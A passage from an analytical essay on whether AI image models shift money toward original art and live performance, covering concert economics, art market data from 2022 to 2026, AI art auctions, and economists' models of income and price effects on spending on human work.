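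A cinema pianist's work was unreproducible in the sense that nobody could repeat a live performance exactly. She still lost her job to recorded music, because most of the audience had come for the film and were satisfied with a recording. Playing live protects performers only when people are paying for the performance. A pianist in a hotel bar is therefore easier to replace with recordings than one in a concert hall, even if she plays the same pieces equally well.

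### File-sharing and ticket prices

In 1999 a program called Napster began letting people copy songs from one another's computers for free. By the record industry's figures, sales of recorded music in the United States fell from $14.6 billion that year to less than $7 billion in 2014. Concert tickets became more expensive over the same period. The economist Alan Krueger, in *The Economics of Real Superstars* (2005), found that the average American ticket price rose by 82% between 1996 and 2003, while consumer prices rose by 17%.

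Krueger favoured an explanation he called the Bowie theory. In 2002 the singer David Bowie predicted that music would become like running water or electricity, and advised musicians to prepare for a lot of touring. The French poet Paul Valéry had made the same comparison in 1928, in a passage that Davis quotes. Krueger added that concerts used to help sell records, which gave bands an economic reason to keep tickets cheap and fill the hall. That reason weakened when fans could copy records for free.

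Suppose a band sells 1,000 − 10p tickets at a price of p dollars, and each person who comes later buys records that earn the band m dollars. Ignoring costs, the band's income is

(p + m)(1,000 − 10p)

The band's total income is highest when p = 50 − m/2. If m is $20, the best ticket price is $40. The band sells 600 tickets and earns $24,000 from tickets and $12,000 from records. If copying reduces m to zero, the best price rises to $50 and 500 people come. Ticket income rises slightly, to $25,000, but total income falls by almost a third, from $36,000 to $25,000. Higher ticket prices can therefore be a sign that musicians are worse off.

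File-sharing can't explain the whole rise in ticket prices, because the rise began before Napster existed. In *Supply Responses to Digital Distribution* (2012), Julie Holland Mortimer, Chris Nosko and Alan Sorensen found that file-sharing reduced album sales but raised concert income for lesser-known artists, perhaps because more people discovered them. It made almost no difference to stars' concert income. That result is compatible with the Bowie theory, since the band in the example earns only 4% more from tickets after losing all its record sales.

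The lesser-known artists probably gained because the free copies were of their own songs, so someone who liked a downloaded track knew which band to see. A person who generates a picture in an illustrator's style may never learn the illustrator's name, so the illustrator gets little publicity from it.

### Live Nation's record year

Concerts have kept growing. Live Nation (2026), the world's largest live entertainment company, reports that 159 million people attended its shows in 2025, 5% more than in 2024. Its revenue rose 9% to $25.2 billion, including $20.9 billion from concerts.

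Candelon, Andres and Manchon (2026), in *AI doesn't end scarcity. It relocates it*, present these figures as an effect of AI. They write that the price of attending in person kept climbing as machine-made output became almost free, but they offer no evidence that one caused the other. Generated music is an unlikely cause, since people stream so little of it. The price rise was also modest. Concert revenue per person rose by about 4%, from roughly $126 to $131, which includes spending on things other than tickets. The company says its cheapest American tickets cost about the same as in 2024.

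Live Nation credits its growth in attendance to stadium shows and markets outside the United States, but it has also been adding venues. Attendance at the venues it operates rose by about 5 million, while its total attendance rose by less than 8 million. Some of the additional attendees might otherwise have gone to another company's shows, so Live Nation's growth may overstate the growth of live music as a whole.

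Rising incomes, pricing that follows demand more closely, and social media have probably helped concerts grow too. Streaming lets people discover acts from other countries, and a fifth of the fans at Live Nation's fifty biggest tours went to see international acts. Paid streaming has also restored much of the record industry's lost revenue, yet concerts have kept growing, so their growth doesn't depend on falling record sales.

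### Who received the gains?

In all these cases, a machine made one thing cheap, and people kept paying for something it didn't supply. People bought photographs for likeness, but some still commissioned portraits from Sargent, and people who copied songs still bought concert tickets. This fits Kelly's advice to sell what can't be copied.

However, a record company still had to pay a singer, and film even raised the cost of the first copy. Benjamin cites a calculation from 1927 that a major film had to reach nine million people to cover its costs. Cheap prints made such audiences possible, and ticket sales paid the actors, camera crews and set builders. An image model makes the first copy cheap, so a bigger audience for pictures wouldn't necessarily create jobs for the people who used to draw them.

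Even when an art form prospered, the gains often went to different people from those who had lost. A miniaturist who ran out of customers in 1850, when Monet was about ten, got nothing from the later success of Impressionism. The cinema musicians of the 1920s were too early to profit from stadium tours. Live Nation's attendance figures also don't show how much a supporting act earns.

Musicians once won a share of the money from the technology that had displaced them. In 1942 the American Federation of Musicians stopped its members from making records, and held out for more than two years until the major record companies agreed to pay royalties into a union fund. The fund paid musicians to give free public concerts. The union won because record companies still needed its members in the studio. Illustrators have less bargaining power because AI companies' models can already produce new pictures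 without them.

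## Has money in the art market moved to originals and performance, and who receives it?

Image models came into wide use in the second half of 2022. Step 5 of the argument predicts that an abundance of generated pictures will raise demand for works that no model can make. If that has happened, the art trade should have benefited, because it mostly sells paintings and sculptures.

### Sales since 2022

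McAndrew (2026), in *The Art Basel and UBS Art Market Report 2026*, estimates that dealers and auction houses sold $59.6 billion of art and antiques in 2025, about an eighth less than in 2022 even before allowing for inflation. Most dealers keep their sales private, so she has to estimate more than half of the total, largely from surveys.

| Measure | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total sales of art and antiques | $68.1 billion | $57.5 billion | $59.6 billion |
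| Works over $1 million, share of fine art auction sales | 61% | 49% | 54% |
| Paintings, sculptures and works on paper, share of dealers' fine art sales | 82% | 85% | 82% |
| Digital, film and video art, share of dealers' fine art sales | 5% | 1% | 3% |
| Three best-selling artists, share of a dealer's sales | 51% | 56% | 58% |

Auction sales fell most for the most expensive works. Sales of works above $10 million dropped by 67% between 2022 and 2024, then rose by 30%, which left them at less than half their 2022 level. Sales of works under $50,000 were only about 4% lower than in 2022.

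Buyers did not move towards traditional media either. Paintings, sculptures and works on paper had the same share of dealers' sales in 2025 as in 2022. Photography's share rose from 3% to 6% in 2025, although a photographer can print the same picture many times.

Recent art did especially badly. In 2022, works less than twenty years old made up about 30% of auction sales of work by artists born after 1910. By 2025, their share had fallen to 19%. NFTs had inflated the 2022 figure, but sales of recent work fell another 18% in 2025, well after the NFT crash. A new painting is no easier to duplicate than an old one, so a general rise in demand for originals should have helped both.

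The auction market then recovered quickly. Sales at Christie's, Sotheby's and Phillips rose by 70% in the first half of 2026, to $6.8 billion (Brady, 2026, *Auction houses made significant recoveries in 2026, ArtTactic report finds*). Art sales alone grew by 83%, according to Ocula. Sales of works priced between $50,000 and $500,000 also grew strongly, so the recovery was not limited to a few very expensive works.

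Memorabilia grew fastest, by 308%. People buy these objects for their history, so the increase fits step 4 well. But memorabilia made up only 1.4% of the three houses' sales, and much of the growth may come from the collection of one businessman, Jim Irsay. The Art Newspaper reports that his collection brought $105.2 million in five auctions that ended in early July.

### Other reasons for the fall and the recovery

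AI probably didn't cause the slump in contemporary art sales. Auction sales of work by artists born after 1945 more than doubled in 2021, as buyers returned after the pandemic, and fell by 30% in 2022, when few people had used an image model. Central banks also raised interest rates sharply in 2022 and 2023, so money tied up in a painting could have earned more elsewhere. The slump doesn't refute the conclusion that AI will make unreproducible art valuable, though, because sales of originals might have fallen further without image models.

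The recovery has ordinary explanations too. Anders Petterson, who runs ArtTactic, the firm that compiled the 2026 figures, told Brady that share prices had made rich buyers richer and that owners who had been waiting for a better market had started to sell. AI may have contributed through the stock market, because collectors made richer by AI companies' shares can pay more for a Monet even if nobody has tired of generated pictures.

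Auction totals also depend on how many people want to sell. If heirs sell two Monets one year and ten the next, all at $10 million each, total sales rise fivefold but no Monet has become more valuable. An unusual number of large estates have been reaching the market. Brady (2026), in *A spate of auction records can't conceal a soft market*, reports that the New York auctions of November 2026 took more than $2.1 billion in a week, much of it from such estates.

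Buyers that week spent more on older art. Christie's took $626.6 million at its 20th-century evening sale, according to Artdaily's *Christie's New York 20th Century Evening Sale achieves $627 million* (2026). Its 21st-century sale two nights later took $146 million, according to Artdaily's *Christie's New York Marquee Week Live sales total $967.2 million* (2026). The same article reports that more than 20 people bid for a Monet about the size of a playing card, which sold for nearly $7 million against an estimate of at most $500,000.

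Some contemporary sales were strong. Artdaily's *Sotheby's sales of contemporary art realize $378.7M in one evening* (2026) reports that Sotheby's more than doubled its total from a year earlier. However, the three most expensive works it lists were by Roy Lichtenstein, Willem de Kooning and Joan Mitchell, who all died decades ago.

Collectors also preferred established names in earlier slumps. McAndrew describes a similar "flight to quality" after the financial crisis of 2008. So collectors may not be choosing old paintings because no image model can have designed them.

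A better test would compare unique paintings with numbered prints by the same artists, using works that sold before 2022 and again afterwards. A change in an artist's popularity or in collectors' wealth should affect both. If the paintings rose in price much more than the prints, and the gap was not already growing before 2022, image models would be a more plausible cause.

### The missing figures for performance

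McAndrew's definition of fine art includes installations and video but has no category for performance or conceptual art, so a work like Cattelan's taped banana could count as an installation or a sculpture.

Museums that buy performance often buy related material too. Bither's *Collecting* lists photographs, films, costumes, sets and the artist's instructions for repeating the piece. A dealer who sold a photograph of a performance would probably report the sale as photography, so spending on performance could double without showing up in the totals.

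The available prices are scattered and old. *At what point did acquiring performance art switch from owning objects* (2010) quotes a Financial Times report that Tino Sehgal's works sold in editions of four to six, at $85,000 to $145,000 each, so a complete edition would bring between $340,000 and $870,000. The performance historian RoseLee Goldberg writes in *Collecting* that sales of live performance are "still relatively few".

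Even famous performance artists may not fetch high prices at auction. Marina Abramović is one of the best known in the world, but The Art Newspaper reported in October 2023 that only six of her works had sold for more than £50,000 at auction. It gave the market's long undervaluing of women as one reason. Auction sales may understate her earnings, since copies of her film *Seven Deaths* started at €250,000 in an edition of five. But the buyer of the film gets a recording, which is easier to keep and resell than a live event.

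There is no good evidence that collectors have moved money into performance since 2022. Concert ticket sales have grown, but ticket buyers are paying for an evening out and don't expect to resell the work.

### What AI art has sold for

In February 2025 Christie's opened an online auction of art made with AI. It took in $728,784, according to Christie's page for the sale, *Augmented Intelligence* (2025). Christie's said this was more than it had expected, in an announcement published by L'Œil de la Photographie. Of the people who registered, 37% had never dealt with Christie's before.

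Christie's AI art auction sold 28 of its 34 works, Brady (2025) reports in *Christie's AI art auction outpaces expectations, bringing in more than $728,000*. In *Christie's first AI art auction sees hits... and plenty of misses*, Gulf News counts 14 works that either did not sell or sold for less than their low estimate. An animation by Refik Anadol sold for $277,200, or 38% of the auction's total. The other 27 works sold for about $16,700 on average.

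Almost 6,500 people signed an open letter asking Christie's to cancel the auction, but Christie's held it as planned. Blooloop quotes the letter's complaint that AI companies "exploit human artists, using their work without permission or payment". The letter is evidence that many people objected to how companies train the models, but it doesn't show how many collectors stayed away.

The robot Ai-Da's portrait of Alan Turing sold for $1.08 million, about one and a half times what that whole auction brought in. The robot had a name, a public career and a human team promoting it, so the buyer got much more than a machine-made likeness of Turing.

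Anadol has since opened Dataland, a museum in Los Angeles that he bills as "the world's first museum of AI arts", Michigan Public (2026) reports. It opened on 20 June 2026 with *Machine Dreams: Rainforest*, which fills five galleries covering 2,300 square metres, according to Art Basel. Lane writes on Google's blog, in *Powering the world's first AI arts museum*, that the company supplies computing services and supports a residency for artists. Visitors can see generated pictures for free on their phones, so they would be going to Dataland for the huge installation or for Anadol's name. Several years of ticket sales would show how many people want that once the novelty has gone.

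These cases suggest that a generated work can be valuable when it has a recognised author, a story and institutional support. They can't show how much each contributes, because Christie's didn't offer anonymous generated pictures for comparison. Institutional support doesn't guarantee a sale. Christie's promoted a work by the American artist Pindar Van Arman as a highlight, but it received no qualifying bids.

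### Who gets paid

When an old painting sells at auction, the money goes to its owner and the auction house. In November 2026, the children of the Argentine sugar magnate Carlos Pedro Blaquier and his wife, Nelly Arrieta, sold twelve works from their parents' collection at Sotheby's. Buyers paid $412 million, including a record $190.4 million for a Van Gogh. The winning bids came to $358 million, and fees added about $54 million.

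In 2025, work by artists born after 1910 made up 45% of all fine art auction sales, and living artists accounted for 39% of that share. Only about 18% of the money at fine art auctions was therefore spent on their work. Most of that went to earlier buyers, though some countries give artists a small royalty on resales.

Living artists usually earn money more directly when a gallery sells their new work. But dealers represent about 32 artists each, and McAndrew found that the three best-selling artists bring in 58% of a dealer's sales on average. That share has risen since 2022, but it was about as high in 2019, before image models could have affected it.

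### Why stars earn so much

In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen explained how small differences in talent can lead to enormous differences in income. His model assumes that a weaker performer is a poor substitute for a better one, and that a performer can serve a much larger audience at little extra cost.

Suppose everyone would pay up to $10 to hear one singer and $9 to hear another. If both fill halls with 100 seats, the first earns $1,000 a night and the second $900. Now suppose each can send a recording to a million people for free, and each listener wants only one. Even if the second singer cuts her price to almost nothing, listeners will still choose the first singer if the first charges slightly less than $1 more. The first singer then earns nearly $1 million, and the second earns almost nothing.

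A painter of unique canvases doesn't fit the second assumption, because she can't sell the same canvas to a million people. She can still become a star if reproductions spread her fame and rich collectors compete for the few canvases she makes. A dancer can reach more people by moving to a bigger theatre, but she can't perform in two theatres at once.

Image models fit Rosen's second assumption much better than painters do, because one model can serve millions of customers. A company with a clearly better model could therefore collect money that used to go to thousands of illustrators. If several companies offer equally good models, competition should instead lead them to pass most of the savings on to customers.

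### A model in which the middle empties

Zhang and Zhang find a different kind of inequality in their January 2026 model. The model assumes that creators vary in skill and that buyers vary in how much they care about quality. In the model, the least skilled creators leave the market, the next group uses AI, and only the most skilled, whose work is much better than the best AI output, keep working by hand.

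The researchers assume that AI work costs 5% as much as human work and can reach 65% of the best human quality. In their main calculation, the price of human work falls from 2.32 to 2.00 units, and the share of consumers who buy it falls from 14.4% to 12.8%. Another 35.4% buy AI work at a price of 1.10. Total spending nearly doubles, but spending on human work falls by 23%. The researchers report that the average price falls by 72.3%, but the figures above give a fall of about 42%.

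The model does not support the strong conclusion. In the model, the price of human work drops by 14% because the people who make it have to compete with a cheap alternative that is good enough for many buyers.

Zhang and Zhang also simulated a market with 50 human creators, three AI models and 1,000 consumers. Almost all the humans left early on, and about 18% of the original number remained at the end. The 18% is not a forecast, because they had searched for settings in which some humans would survive. They also assumed that AI would improve much faster at technical work than at creative work. If it improved quickly at both, less of the market would be left for humans.

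The model doesn't account for customers who pay a local portrait painter partly for the painter's company. An average painter may keep these customers even if image-generating AI makes better likenesses. The model is more useful for predicting what will happen to people who sell stock pictures and routine illustrations.

Auction sales of works between $50,000 and $250,000 fell by 29% from 2010 to 2025, while sales above $10 million grew. The middle of the market seems to have shrunk, but auction prices are only rough evidence of AI's effect, because the trend began long before image models and a higher price doesn't necessarily mean a better painting.

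### If illustrators turn to handmade work

An illustrator who loses clients to image models might start painting portraits or selling handmade prints. If many illustrators do this, they could lower the pay of people who already make a living that way, because the number of painters can grow even though each painter's time is limited.

Suppose ten portrait painters in a town each sell 30 portraits a year at £400, earning £12,000 each. Five illustrators then join them, and all fifteen paint 30 portraits a year. If the price elasticity of demand is 1.5, the price has to fall to about £305 for all the portraits to sell. The town's spending on portraits rises from £120,000 to about £137,000, but each painter's income falls to about £9,200. To keep the price at £400, demand would have to grow by half, as the number of painters did.

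Many illustrators lack the skills or contacts to sell paintings, which could soften this effect for existing painters but doesn't help the illustrators. The newcomers might also soften it by finding customers who had never thought of sitting for a portrait. Some buyers seem more willing to deal with artists directly. In a survey of wealthy collectors that McAndrew cites, the share of their art spending that went straight to artists rose from 10% in 2021 to 20% in 2025.

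More artists can end up sharing the same money, as gallery figures show. Dealers who sell only new work represented an average of 29 artists in 2025, up from 23 the year before, while their average sales fell 1% to $1.3 million. Sales per artist therefore fell from about $57,000 to $45,000. These per-artist figures are rough because different dealers answer the survey each year and an artist can have more than one gallery. Some dealers said they had taken on more artists to attract new collectors. Nothing suggests that the new artists used to be illustrators.

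Crowding is less of a threat to famous artists, because a collector who wants a David Hockney won't accept a portrait by a former stock illustrator, however cheap it is. The newcomers mostly compete with little-known painters and with one another.

### Losing the work that trains artists

Bertram objects that artists depend on people who live by routine work, which suggests a slower effect. Commodity work pays artists while they develop and gives them practice. An illustrator who draws thirty products a month for a catalogue learns to work quickly, take criticism and finish things. If image models replace those jobs, fewer people may become good enough to make the art that collectors and museums will want later.

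Andy Warhol drew shoe advertisements in the 1950s, before he became famous as an artist. In 2025, his works sold for a total of $147 million at auction. He might have succeeded without commercial work, so his career doesn't show that artists need it. But beginners who hope to follow the same path today have to compete with AI image generators for illustration jobs like his.

She could replace the income by waiting tables or teaching, but waiting tables wouldn't give her the same practice. Art schools can provide practice, though most charge for it.

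Galleries might help some beginners, since McAndrew reports that they often use profits from their most successful artists to support those who don't sell yet. However, 38% of dealers were less profitable in 2025 than the year before, and a small gallery can lose most of its income if one star leaves. A successful artist who sells directly from her studio also stops helping her gallery pay for less successful ones. And a gallery is unlikely to take on someone who hasn't yet had the chance to become good.

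Current figures show little sign of a shortage of artists. One dealer complained to McAndrew of "a lack of emerging artists and new talent", but dealers represented more artists on average in 2025 than in 2024. It may be too early to tell, since an artist who missed out on a first illustration job in 2023 might not have been ready for a gallery until the 2030s.

If a shortage develops, it could raise the price of good new art, because collectors would have fewer artists to choose from. The strong conclusion would then be right about prices, but partly because the loss of commodity work had reduced the amount of good art.

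## Will a richer society spend more of its income on human-made art?

Step 5 of the argument is that abundant pictures raise demand for works no model can make. One version of that claim depends on people getting richer as machines make more things cheaply. That could take decades, so a few years of auction results can't settle step 5. Economists have long studied how growth affects the price of live performance. In 2026 two of them, Alex Imas and Philip Trammell, disagreed about whether growth would also raise the share of income people spend on human work.

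### Why a string quartet keeps getting more expensive

Baumol and Bowen's *Performing Arts* (1966) tried to explain why theatres and orchestras were always short of money. One of its examples, which New Music USA's *New Music Economics (Part 2)* quotes, is a 45-minute Schubert quartet. Performing it takes four players 45 minutes each, or three hours of labour, and nobody has found a way to do it in much less. In the American economy as a whole, output per hour of work had been growing by about 2% a year for half a century.

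Musicians' pay has to keep up with everyone else's, or they will leave for other jobs. If everyone earns £20 an hour, and a factory lamp and a quartet performance each take three hours of labour, both cost £60, ignoring rehearsals and materials. If the factory's output per hour grows 2% a year, it doubles in about 35 years, so wages can double to £40 an hour while the lamp still costs £60. The performance still takes three hours of labour, so it now costs £120. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

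The name is misleading, as Rushton points out in *B is for Baumol & Bowen*, because these costs rise only when a society is getting richer. In the example, a lamp-maker can still hire the quartet for three hours' pay, but three hours' pay now buys two lamps.

If everyone earns the same wage and wages are the only cost, live music's share of total spending equals musicians' share of total working hours. A higher ticket price therefore doesn't show that society is spending a larger share of its income on music. That share would rise only if a larger part of the workforce played music for a living.

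Growth can even put live musicians out of work. Rushton's Canadian high school hired professional bands for four or five dances a year. Soon after he left, disc jockeys replaced them because ticket sales to pupils no longer covered the price of a serious band. Canada was getting richer, but live bands weren't getting cheaper as recordings were.

### Price effects and income effects

Growth affects spending on live art in two ways. One is the price effect, in which live art becomes more expensive relative to manufactured goods and people buy less of it. Whether they also spend less on it depends on the price elasticity of demand. If the relative price of live music doubles and the elasticity is 0.5, people buy 29% less and spend 41% more. If the elasticity is 2, they buy 75% less and spend half as much. Schools that could hire a disc jockey instead of a band were probably closer to the second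 case.

The income effect comes from people being able to afford more of everything. Its size depends on the income elasticity, the percentage change in spending on a good when income rises by one per cent and prices stay the same. If this elasticity is constant, the share of income that people spend on the good is

share = kY^(η−1)

Here Y is income, η is the income elasticity, and k is a constant. The share rises with income if η is above 1 and falls if η is below 1. For example, a household might earn £40,000 a year and spend £200 of it, or 0.5%, on art. If its income doubles and η is 1.5, it will spend about £566, or 0.71%. If η is 0.5, it will spend about £283, or 0.35%. Artists receive more money in both cases, so their income can grow even as art's share of the economy shrinks.

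### Imas's forecast

Imas, who is now director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, bases his forecast in *What will be scarce?* partly on the history of farming. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now, although farms produce far more. Food became cheap, but people could eat only so much, so the money they saved went first to manufactured goods and later to services.

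Imas expects AI to do something similar to commodities in general. As their prices fall, the same pay buys more, and people who already have enough commodities spend what they save on other things. He thinks many of these will be goods and services whose value depends partly on the person who provides them, which he calls the relational sector. Besides art, it includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality. He notes that Starbucks tried to run its cafés with more machines and fewer workers, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas.

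He also looks at what rich people buy today. In a 2022 American survey, the highest-income fifth of households spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the lowest-income fifth. The ratio was higher for eating out, entertainment and education. But these categories are only a rough guide to demand for human work, because entertainment includes televisions, and parents who pay school fees may care more about exam results than about having a human teacher.

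Imas also expects demand to last because the wish to own what others can't have is hard to satisfy. His experiments with T-shirts and prints are evidence that people have this wish, but they don't show how it changes as people get richer.

Even if the desire never fades, art's share of income may not grow. In Imas and Madarász's model, a print's worth to its owner depends on how much she values it for its own sake and how much it is valued by people who have to go without it. If everyone's income and both of these values double, the print's price doubles too, and its share of income stays the same. The share rises only if people's valuations grow faster than their incomes. People who want something exclusive could also buy beach houses instead of art.

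### How much of past change did rising incomes cause?

Imas's main evidence for strong income effects is an estimate that they account for over 75% of structural change, the movement of work and spending between sectors as economies grow. The estimate comes from a 2019 revision of Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri's *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (2015). The paper fits a model of demand to postwar data from 39 countries to separate the effects of prices and incomes on employment in agriculture, manufacturing and services.

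In a 2020 version, Comin and colleagues put the figure at over 73%. Of the change their model predicted within countries in services employment relative to manufacturing, price effects alone accounted for 27% and income effects alone for 84%. These add up to more than 100% because prices and incomes moved together. Crediting prices with all of the overlap leaves 73% for income. The same calculation gives 98% for agriculture relative to manufacturing. In the published article's abstract, they wrote only that income effects account for "the bulk" of the change.

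These percentages describe the model's predictions, which fit services less well than farming. The model predicted only 57% as much variation in services employment relative to manufacturing as there was in the data. The economist Timo Boppart used a different model of demand for the United States and found that income and price effects were about equally important.

*Two Types of Tertiarization* (2026) suggests that the size of the service sector is an imperfect measure of what households want, partly because firms also use services when they invest. In its estimates of how strongly services' share rises with income, the coefficient is 0.39 for the service content of household demand but only 0.22 for the service sector's share of the economy. The 0.22 drops to about zero after removing changes that all countries experienced in the same year. The household estimate supports Imas's view that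 richer households want more services, but the weaker result for the whole sector makes it less certain that a country's service sector grows because its own people are getting richer.

None of these estimates is about art. "Services" includes banks, hospitals and shops. When Comin and colleagues divided the economy into nine sectors, finance, insurance and real estate had the highest income elasticity. For services as a whole, they estimated an elasticity of 1.29 in Tanzania in 2000 but only 1.04 in the Netherlands. At 1.04, doubling income would raise services' share of spending from 70% to just 72%.

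The Dutch figure is low partly because the income elasticities of everything people buy must average 1, weighted by spending, so a sector that already accounts for most spending can't have an elasticity far above 1. A small category such as live dance could have a much higher elasticity. Imas told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that economists don't have the demand data they would need for such forecasts.

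### A formula in which human work takes almost everything

Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch, considers a more distant future in which machines can do everything people can. They could also invent products and run companies. People would then have to earn their wages from human-intrinsic goods, such as a concert by a human performer. In March 2026, in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, he used a simple formula to show how such goods could still end up with nearly all spending:

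u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Here u is a person's satisfaction, K is the amount of machine-made goods she has, L is the amount of human work she buys, and e is about 2.718. Machine-made goods can give her at most 10 units of satisfaction, and human work at most 1. So she doesn't have an especially strong taste for human work and could live well without it.

In a competitive market, prices are proportional to what one more unit is worth to buyers. That is 10e^(−K) for machine-made goods and e^(−L) for human work. Multiplying each price by the quantity gives the share of spending that goes to human work:

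share = Le^(−L) / (Le^(−L) + 10Ke^(−K))

The supply of human work can't grow much, since there is at most one worker per person. The table keeps L at 1 while K rises.

| Machine-made goods (K) | Worth of one more machine-made unit | Worth of one more unit of human work | Share spent on human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.05 | 0.37 | 29% |
| 1 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.37 | 99% |

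Buyers spend a larger share of their income on human work because they have so many machine-made goods that another one is worth almost nothing to them. They don't come to like human work more or get more of it. A singer still benefits, because her fee buys far more machine-made goods than it used to.

The share also falls from 29% to 9% before it starts to rise. If the formula were right, human work's share could fall for a long time before rising, so a falling share today wouldn't refute the long-run forecast.

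Human work is a luxury in this model. When K averages 5, someone with less than 38% of the average budget buys none, while the very richest spend about five sixths of their budget on it. Imas sees a similar pattern among rich households.

### Other scarce things and new inventions

Trammell doubts that human work will end up with nearly all spending, the outcome shown in the bottom row of the table, because natural beaches, minerals and restricted road lanes are also scarce, and any of them could take a growing share. In the United States, mining makes up 1.2% of the economy, slightly more than all arts, entertainment and recreation at 1.1%. Wages in that sector make up less than 0.6% of the economy.

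His list of scarce things includes historical artifacts, and a Monet is one. If rich people in 2100 spent a tenth of their income on old paintings, unreproducible art would be extremely valuable, but living artists would get none of that money.

Competition also keeps people from ever having enough of some things. If one side in a lawsuit hires a better legal team, the other has a reason to do the same. Spending on machine-made legal advice, advertising or weapons could therefore keep growing even as each unit got cheaper.

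Trammell puts more weight on new inventions. In his first formula, machine-made goods can never provide more than 10 units of satisfaction. He suggests replacing that fixed ceiling with a number, N, that rises as people or machines invent new kinds of goods:

u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

With L at 1 and both K and N at 10, human work gets 9% of spending. If K then rises to 100 while N stays at 10, the share rises to 99%. But if inventions raise N to 100 as well, the share falls to 1%. The forecast therefore depends on whether the supply of machine-made goods grows faster than the range of things people want from machines.

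Soft drinks have followed the second path. Coca-Cola's original drink made up more than half of American soda sales in 1940 and makes up less than a fifth now, although no other company can sell it. Companies kept inventing new drinks rather than flooding the market with one rival until people were sick of it.

Trammell also compares the *Mona Lisa*, worth perhaps $900 million based on an old insurance valuation, with the film *The Da Vinci Code*, which earned about $1.2 billion in cinemas in today's money. This example supports his argument less well, because actors, writers and camera crews made the film. It shows that a work millions can watch may earn more than a unique object is worth, but not that audiences prefer machines to people.

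Past growth gives his view some support. Both economists cite research by Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer Americans spend a larger share of their budgets on goods that take a lot of labour to produce. Yet labour's share of national income fell as the country got richer, because new technology made capital (machines, buildings and other productive assets) more useful. Imas accepts this finding and says labour's share may keep falling. He claims only that the relational sector will remain a substantial part of the economy.

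### Even a free concert takes an evening

Money may not be what limits how much human-made art people enjoy. In another formula, Trammell uses L for the fraction of her time that someone spends on a human-intrinsic good, and N for the quality of what machines offer:

u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^(−K)) + L

Her satisfaction is 1 if she spends all her time on human performances, and N(1 − e^(−K)) if she spends it all on machine-made experiences. Once the second value exceeds 1, any time she spends on human work makes her worse off. If K is 3 and N is 0.9, for example, machine-made experiences would give her a satisfaction of 0.86, so she spends all her time on human performances. If N rises to 1.1, they would give her 1.05, so she spends no time on human performances, even if the tickets are free.

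This sudden switch happens because the formula treats every hour of human performance as equally good. Most people probably enjoy their first concert of the month more than their tenth. If the first is worth 3 to someone, the second 2 and the third 1, and an evening of machine-made entertainment is worth 1.5, she will go to two concerts. As machine-made entertainment improved, she would gradually go to fewer concerts, but she might never give up the first.

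Trammell acknowledges that a concertgoer can enjoy, in a few minutes, a song that took years to write and a technique that took years to learn. Audiences' limited time may therefore hurt an average performer more than an exceptional one.

Paintings take up little time, but they need space, and Trammell counts space as a limit too. A hand-painted canvas takes up wall space that could hold a screen showing a different generated picture every day. Wall space matters less to a collector who keeps her paintings in storage.

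One reader of Trammell's essay objected that almost everyone would rather live in a future with other people than be the only human in it. That is surely true, but most human company is free, so someone could spend every evening with friends and never buy a ticket or a painting.

### Singers in medieval Mongolia

Trammell imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000. She sees that people are getting better at producing horses, cheese and yurts, while singing a song takes as much work as ever, and concludes that people will eventually have all the yurts they want and spend nearly all their income on singers. A thousand years later, Mongolians spend almost nothing on singers, because other people have invented new things to buy, such as cars and smartphones.

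Trammell made the same point about societies in general in a comment on Imas's essay. He wrote that people are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages, and the share they spend on human performers is still about zero. He told Patel that he expects it to stay negligible, though he thinks it could go either way.

Performers can earn much more even if their share of income stays tiny. If they received 0.2% of income throughout, and total income grew a hundredfold, their earnings would have grown a hundredfold too. Recording helps explain the low share, because one singer can now serve millions of listeners who would once have needed thousands of singers. So Trammell's comparison is good evidence that growth doesn't automatically give performers a larger share, but it does little to show that people have stopped caring about singing.

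Imas replied that performers are the wrong group to look at. He gave Patel the example of a doctor, who spends much of her day filling in insurance forms and calling drug companies. Machines could take over those tasks, and patients might still pay for a person to explain the diagnosis and support them. By his count, nearly 50 million people in the United States work in sectors where the human element matters, including education, care and hospitality.

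It isn't clear how much of what those 50 million people earn depends on their being human. Imas suggests asking consumers what they would pay for a service done entirely by machines and what they would pay if a person did one part of it. Until someone does this on a large scale, the number of people in these jobs is only an upper limit on how many the preference for human service could support.

In his reply, Imas doesn't dispute that performers receive a tiny share of spending, and his forecast doesn't depend on that share growing. It could come true if people hired more nurses and tutors while spending a smaller share of their income on concerts and paintings. A family that pays for a private tutor has less left for a portrait. So step 5 could be wrong about art even if Imas is right about the economy.

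The two economists also disagree about what the spending of today's rich shows. Imas points out that billionaires buy handmade clothes and art by known makers although they could have any machine-made substitute. Trammell answers that they may do so only because nobody has yet invented the machine-made things they would like better. Researchers could test this by tracking the richest households' spending over several decades. If the share spent on live performance and new art grew even as new gadgets kept arriving, that would support Imas's view.

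### Whose income rises?

The income effect applies only to people whose incomes rise. An illustrator who loses half her clients to image models can buy cheaper goods, but she may have to give up concerts. Readers of Imas's essay objected that he seemed to assume the gains from AI would be widely shared, when they might go mostly to a few owners of technology companies.

Concentrated income doesn't necessarily reduce spending on art, because art is a luxury. Suppose a town has 100 households, each with an income of £40,000, that spend 2% of any income above £30,000 on art. Each household spends £200, and the town spends £20,000, or 0.5% of its income. If everyone's income doubles, the town spends £100,000. If one household receives the entire £4 million increase instead, the town still spends £100,000, because that household spends £80,200 and the other 99 spend £19,800.

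If the rich household instead puts nine tenths of its gain into shares and treats only the rest as income to spend, the town spends £28,000 on art. That is more than before, but only 0.35% of the town's doubled income.

Patel thinks the second case is closer to how the richest people behave. He observes that Mark Zuckerberg may spend money on martial arts instructors and dancers, but keeps most of his wealth in Meta shares. Trammell adds that people who never tire of accumulating wealth save more than others, so over time they will own more of it, and their preferences would increasingly shape the economy. They may also compete for status by owning companies or sports teams instead of paying for human service.

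Imas expects returns on investment to fall if people have all the machine-made goods they want, which would give the rich more reason to spend. He also points out that the great industrialists of the past built libraries. Patel replies that they did so partly because they were going to die, and that a trust, or a much longer life, could keep a fortune growing. If Trammell and Patel are right, much of the new wealth may never reach artists.

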